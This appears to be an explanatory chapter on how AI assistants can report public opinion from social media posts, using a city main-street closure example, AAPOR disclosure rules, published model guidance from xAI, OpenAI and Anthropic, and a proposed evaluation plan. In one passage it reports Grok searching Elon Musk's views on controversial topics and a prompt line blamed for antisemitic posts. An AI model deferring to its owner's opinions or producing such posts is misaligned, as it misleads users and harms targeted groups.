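After identifying whose opinion a question is about, an assistant still has to choose an answer that the retrieved posts can support. Careless wording can mislead even when the analysis was careful, because most readers will take "people think" to mean the public.

### Choosing the kind of answer

The assistant can work through these steps in order:

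1. If the user wants to know whether a claim is true, look for evidence about the claim.
2. If the question is about a platform, describe the posts, name the platform and count each author once.
3. If the question is about the public, search for a sound, recent poll. Lead with its result and use posts only to explain people's reasons.
4. If there is no such poll, run a documented correction, provided the sample is good enough.
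5. Otherwise, describe the range of views without giving proportions.

A sound poll covers the right population, asks about the proposal in question and comes from a pollster who publishes the method. A survey on whether the council should reduce traffic doesn't show whether residents want the main street closed to cars. How recent the poll must be depends on the subject. Views on the death penalty may hardly change in a year, while a poll about a minister can be out of date a day after a scandal. An old poll is still worth reporting with its date and a note of what has happened since. If several sound polls disagree, the assistant should give all their results or an average, not just the most striking one.

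Assistants often skip the third step, as GPT and Gemini did in Miyazaki and Thompson's Senate study.

The fourth step requires a sample that includes people from every large group and has a margin of error small enough to be useful. The conclusion should also hold if one side is somewhat more likely to post. The sample of 30 residents who wrote the 44 posts about the main street meets none of these conditions. It includes no one over 64. Weighting it to match the city's adults lowers the effective sample size from 30 to 24, which gives a margin of error of 20 points either way. If opponents were 1.5 times as likely to post as supporters, the corrected estimate of 50% opposition would drop to 40%. The assistant should therefore go to the fifth step.

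### Two answers from the same 44 posts

Suppose a resident asks what people in the city think of the plan. A poor answer might read:

> Around 60% of residents oppose closing the main street to cars. They fear that shops will lose customers and that ambulances will be slower. Others welcome a quieter, safer street.

The 60% is accurate for the 30 people who posted (18 of them were against), but the answer applies it to the whole city. It also repeats the worry about ambulances without mentioning that nobody gave any evidence for it. A better answer from the same posts would be:

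> I found no recent poll of residents, so it isn't clear which side has more support. On X, 30 residents posted about the plan between 20 November and 3 December. Opponents worried about lost trade and slower ambulances, but none gave evidence about ambulance times. Supporters wanted safer crossings and cleaner air. A few people said they rely on being driven to the pharmacy. None of the 30 appeared to be over 64, and most residents don't use X.

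This answer is more than two and a half times as long, but most of the added text is information the reader needs. If the resident had asked only about X, the answer should also have given the split of 18 to 12.

Leaving out percentages isn't enough, because many ordinary phrases also imply numbers.

| Phrase | What readers may conclude | Wording that the posts can support |
|---|---|---|
| "People think…" | The public thinks this | "People who posted on X said…" |
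| "Opinion is divided" | The two sides are about equal | "Residents who posted disagreed" |
| "There is a growing backlash" | More people are opposed than before | "More accounts posted against the plan this week than last week" |
| "A small minority" | Few people in the city | "Three of the 30 people who posted" |

A user who asks "Why does everyone hate the plan?" assumes a majority that nobody has measured. The assistant should point this out before it lists the opponents' reasons.

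### What to disclose

Pollsters already have rules for this. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which the association's members amended in June, covers studies of social media posts as well as surveys. It binds researchers and not chatbots, but most of its requirements would fit into a short note below an assistant's answer. For the main street, the note could look like this:

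| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults living in the city |
| Source | Posts on X, grouped by author |
| Selection | Two searches for the street's name with "cars" or "traffic", newest posts first |
| Dates of posts | 20 November to 3 December 2026 |
| Number | 44 posts by 30 people |
| Screening | Shops and newspapers excluded; no check for bots |
| Use of AI | A language model chose the posts and judged each author's stance and age; nobody checked its work |
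| Weighting | None |
| Precision | Not a random sample, so no margin of error |
| Who is missing | Residents who don't use X or don't post; no authors over 64 found |

In some of these entries, the assistant admits that it did nothing. The code still requires them, since researchers who didn't weight their data or check its quality must say so explicitly.

The last row goes beyond the code's specific requirements. AAPOR asks researchers to describe which parts of the population their design could not reach, but only for random samples. For posts and other self-selected samples, it has only a general requirement to acknowledge limitations. Coverage is usually a much bigger problem for posts than for a random sample, so an assistant should always describe this limitation.

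In 2015, AAPOR began to allow measures of precision for non-random samples, provided researchers describe the model behind the figure and how they validated its assumptions (AAPOR, 2016). Without that description, the 2026 code requires researchers to state that the sample was not random and that no measure of precision is available. An assistant that corrects its sample can therefore report "50%, give or take 20 points", but only if it adds that the 20 points account only for chance and rest on the assumption that residents who post think like residents of the same age who don't.

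AAPOR also reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human respondents. Data from simulated respondents clearly don't qualify. Stances a model infers from posts are a harder case, because real people wrote the posts but never answered a question. The assistant can avoid the problem by calling its result "an estimate based on posts."

Most readers won't want ten rows of method after every answer. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* allow a short report to refer readers to a fuller account elsewhere, so an assistant could put the table behind a link. The answer itself should still give the platform, the dates, the number of people and the most important missing group, because many readers won't open the link. The same guidance allows companies to describe proprietary methods in general terms, so a developer could explain how it weights posts without publishing its code.

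### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish some of their rules for handling contested subjects. These mainly cover which viewpoints an answer should include and whether the model should give its own. They contain much less guidance on how many people hold each view.

#### Grok

The Grok 4 prompt that Willison posted as simonw (2025) included instructions to use sources that represent all parties and to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". In another published version, this assumption also covered viewpoints from X users.

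In the main street case, the request for all parties would help Grok find both sides, even if one rarely posts. But one post from each side would satisfy the request as well as fifteen would, and the resulting mixture wouldn't show how many residents are on each side.

The warning about bias doesn't specify which way the bias runs or how to correct for it. A model that applies it to the media might also discount a newspaper's poll, although a poll is a measurement and not the newspaper's viewpoint. The version that mentions X users is better suited to questions about opinion because it at least discourages the model from treating posts as a neutral sample. The prompt also told Grok not to mention its instructions unless a user asked. Grok could still disclose which posts it read, but users who didn't ask would not learn that it had deliberately sought out opposing sources.

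These instructions date from 2025 and may have changed. xAI's published prompt history has also been incomplete. In July 2025, Willison noticed that it lacked a line xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

#### ChatGPT

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on October 29, 2026. This version organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An August update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how a model should handle unsupported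 premises and added a section on being clear about its limits.

Together, these principles favour the better answer about the main street. They also support correcting the user who asks why everyone hates the plan.

An older rule is harder to apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view". Under that heading, OpenAI asked the model to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This works when a poll or a scientific review exists. When a user asks what the public thinks and no poll exists, the model would already need to know the answer to divide its attention this way. The rule also doesn't specify whether "acceptance" means acceptance by experts or by the public, which can differ greatly on subjects such as nuclear power.

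Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. An example with 44 posts, no poll and a lopsided sample would be a useful addition.

#### Claude

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should express no more confidence than it has and acknowledge what it doesn't know. On divisive political questions, Claude should normally offer balanced information and keep its own opinion to itself. The constitution does not allow even-handedness to justify false balance when the evidence is clear.

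Willison (2026) quotes a prompt for Claude Opus 5 that applies this approach to a dispute over export controls. The prompt tells Claude to give a fair and accurate account without personal opinions, and to check for newer information when it can search.

The "60%" answer conflicts most directly with the rule about confidence, because 30 self-selected people cannot justify that figure. But the constitution does not explain how to judge confidence in a sample of posts. A model trying to follow the rule could still be overconfident if it doesn't account for the search favouring popular posts. The phrase "balanced information" also leaves open whether two sides of very different sizes should get equal space.

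### How summaries change what readers believe

Even an accurate summary can give readers the wrong idea of what most people think. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries of social media discussions can change what readers think the majority view is and how balanced they think the discussion was. They also cite evidence that conversational search can lead people to read more of what they already agree with, especially when the system reinforces their view.

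The people a summary quotes may influence readers more than the figures it gives. In 1994, Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt published experiments with invented news reports that stated how many people held a view and then quoted individuals. Participants' estimates of majority opinion depended much more on the mix of people quoted than on the stated figures. If an assistant writes that 18 of 30 people oppose a plan and then quotes three opponents and no supporters, many readers will probably remember it as deeply unpopular.

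Summaries can also leave out minority views. Goyal and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and others that compared the perspectives in sets of user-written texts with the perspectives in their summaries. Both AI-written summaries and the human-written ones that researchers use as references could under-represent some perspectives. Humans evidently find it difficult to represent them all too, so an AI that imitates human summaries may learn to under-represent some.

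A summary can omit a minority view without being biased against it. Suppose 3 of the 30 residents say they need a car to reach the pharmacy, while the other objections and the arguments in favour each come from at least 6 people. A model that reports the four most common points will leave out the pharmacy. Yet the three residents know the problem first-hand, and a council could easily act on it, for example by allowing disabled drivers through. An assistant should choose points partly for what they add, and say when only a few people raised one.

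Retrieval systems miss some views, and better instructions for writing the summary cannot restore them. Agrawal and colleagues mention a test called BERDS, in which retrieval systems found all the relevant perspectives on a question in only 40% of cases. In another test, PIR, the systems favoured texts supporting a claim over texts opposing it.

### Whether each side should get equal space

Giving both sides the same space can also mislead readers. If 95% of residents want a dangerous crossing repaired and 5% don't, a paragraph for each suggests that the city is evenly split. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum discussion of the first version of OpenAI's rules, argues that "both sides" answers risk false equivalence and that models should instead separate factual claims from value judgments.

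In a study published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. Those who did were worse at telling the claims on which the panel largely agreed from those on which it was split, even though they could see the exact numbers. An assistant that leads with a poll and then quotes one person from each side may cause the same confusion.

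Giving each view space in proportion to how many people hold it has its own drawbacks. The assistant has to know the proportions, and a view's popularity doesn't determine how many words it needs. Explaining why a disabled resident depends on a car takes as long whether 3% or 30% of residents are in that position. Someone deciding how to vote also needs to understand the less popular argument.

These difficulties are easier to manage if the assistant keeps the numbers apart from the reasons. When it has a sound poll, it should state the result first and then explain each side's reasons at whatever length they need, without pairing quotations as if they were equal. When it has no poll, roughly equal space is reasonable for a dispute about values, as long as the assistant says that this doesn't show which side is larger. Factual disputes don't require equal space. If the ambulance service has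 measured response times on streets that closed earlier, the assistant should report its findings and need not give half the paragraph to residents who believe otherwise.

### A test plan

Few existing tests check any of this. Agrawal and colleagues surveyed 36 datasets for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved text and found only one that tested how well a system combines opinions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's general set of tests for whether its models follow the Model Spec. Questions about public opinion would fit well in such a set.

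#### Questions with known answers

An evaluator needs questions that good surveys have answered but whose answers the assistant can't look up. Otherwise, the test will measure only whether the assistant can find a poll. One solution is to ask polling organisations for results before they publish them, then run each question twice. Before publication, the assistant should either estimate cautiously or decline to give proportions. After publication, it should find the poll and lead with its results.

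The questions should cover both uncontroversial and controversial subjects, because models may search differently for each. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinion on subjects such as abortion but not on the best type of mango, so a test with only uncontroversial questions would have missed the problem.

The simplest score is the absolute error, the number of percentage points between the estimate and the survey result. As with election estimates, the assistant also has to beat simple methods: the uncorrected share of authors, the most recent earlier poll on a similar subject, and a constant guess of 50%. The survey has a margin of error too, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little.

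#### Scoring uncertainty

The assistant should also give a range that it expects to contain the true figure 90% of the time. Checking how often the ranges succeed is not enough on its own, because an assistant could reach 90% by answering "0% to 100%" nine times out of ten. The interval score, a standard measure in forecasting, also penalises wide ranges. For a 90% range it is

score = width of range + 20 × distance by which the range misses the answer

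Lower scores are better. The 20 is 2 divided by 10%, the share of cases in which the range may miss. Suppose a survey later finds that 50% of residents support a plan.

| Stated range | Width | Missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 60% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 30% to 70% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 55% to 65% | 10 | 5 | 110 |

The narrow range that misses by 5 points scores worse than a range of 0% to 100%. An answer that gives no proportions can count as that full range, so estimating improves the assistant's score only when it has good enough information.

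#### Repeated runs

Answers from Reddit's search engine can vary considerably between identical queries, so the evaluator should ask each question several times. Suppose five runs return support levels of 45%, 48%, 55%, 62% and 70%. Their standard deviation is about 10 points, so an assistant that claims accuracy within 5 points is overconfident, even before considering bias.

Some of the runs should use a fixed set of posts instead of a live search. If the answers still vary, the model is reading the same posts differently each time. If they become stable, the variation came from the search.

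#### Changed wording, language and country

Some changes to a question should not affect the answer. Asking about American opinion in Spanish instead of English does not change the target population, so the estimate should stay about the same. The estimate should also stay about the same if the question is "Do residents support the closure?" instead of "Do residents oppose the closure?", once the evaluator has reversed the percentages.

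The assistant's answer should change when the country in the question changes. If it gives the same figures for Canada and the United States, it may be relying on American posts for both. Questions about countries that block the platform are especially informative. If a user asks what people in Turkmenistan think, an assistant that searches only X should explain that hardly anyone there can post on it. If the question is about Brazilian opinion during 2024, the assistant should warn that Brazil blocked X for several weeks that year.

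#### Duplicated posts

A fixed set of posts also lets the evaluator test how an assistant handles repetition. Suppose 28 of the 44 posts about the main street oppose the closure. The evaluator can add 20 more posts in different ways.

| Posts added | Share of posts against | Share of people against | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 60% | – |
| 20 copies from one existing opponent | 75% | 60% | Nothing |
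| 20 posts from 20 new opponents | 75% | 76% | The description of who posted |

An assistant that fails the second row is counting posts instead of people. The third row detects an assistant that passes the second only because it ignores all new posts.

Another version tests whether the assistant treats repetition of a claim as evidence that it is true. Twenty residents share the same leaflet, which claims that the closure will slow ambulances. The assistant may report that more people are worried about ambulances, but it should not become more confident that ambulances will be slower. The evaluator should also include a reworded copy of the leaflet, because a model that recognises exact copies may still mistake a paraphrase for independent support.

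#### What readers take away

The final test involves people. Agrawal and colleagues propose an overall measure that has three parts:

total = distance from population to retrieved posts + α × distance from population to reader's impression + β × largest distance for any demographic group

Each distance is the Wasserstein distance described earlier, and α and β weight the second and third parts. The last part prevents a system from doing well on average while badly misrepresenting, for example, older people. Agrawal and colleagues don't compute this total in their experiments. For the second part, they asked annotators which of two answers they preferred. These preferences don't show whether either answer gave the annotators an accurate impression.

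An evaluator can measure readers' impressions by showing the answer to a few hundred people and asking what percentage of residents they now think support the plan. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is the difference between their average guess and the survey result. If readers guess 30% on average and the survey finds 48%, the answer has misled them by 18 points, even if every sentence in it was true. When the answer says that the numbers are unknown, readers should also be able to choose "can't tell", and most of them should choose it. The evaluator can then ask which arguments readers remember, to check whether they include any minority view.

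The test needs many questions. An assistant whose 90% ranges contain the true figure 90% of the time could easily score anywhere from 77% to 100% on a test of 20 questions. With 200 questions, its score should fall between 86% and 94%, which is narrow enough to detect an assistant whose 90% ranges contain the true figure only 61% of the time, as those of PoSSUM's final poll did.
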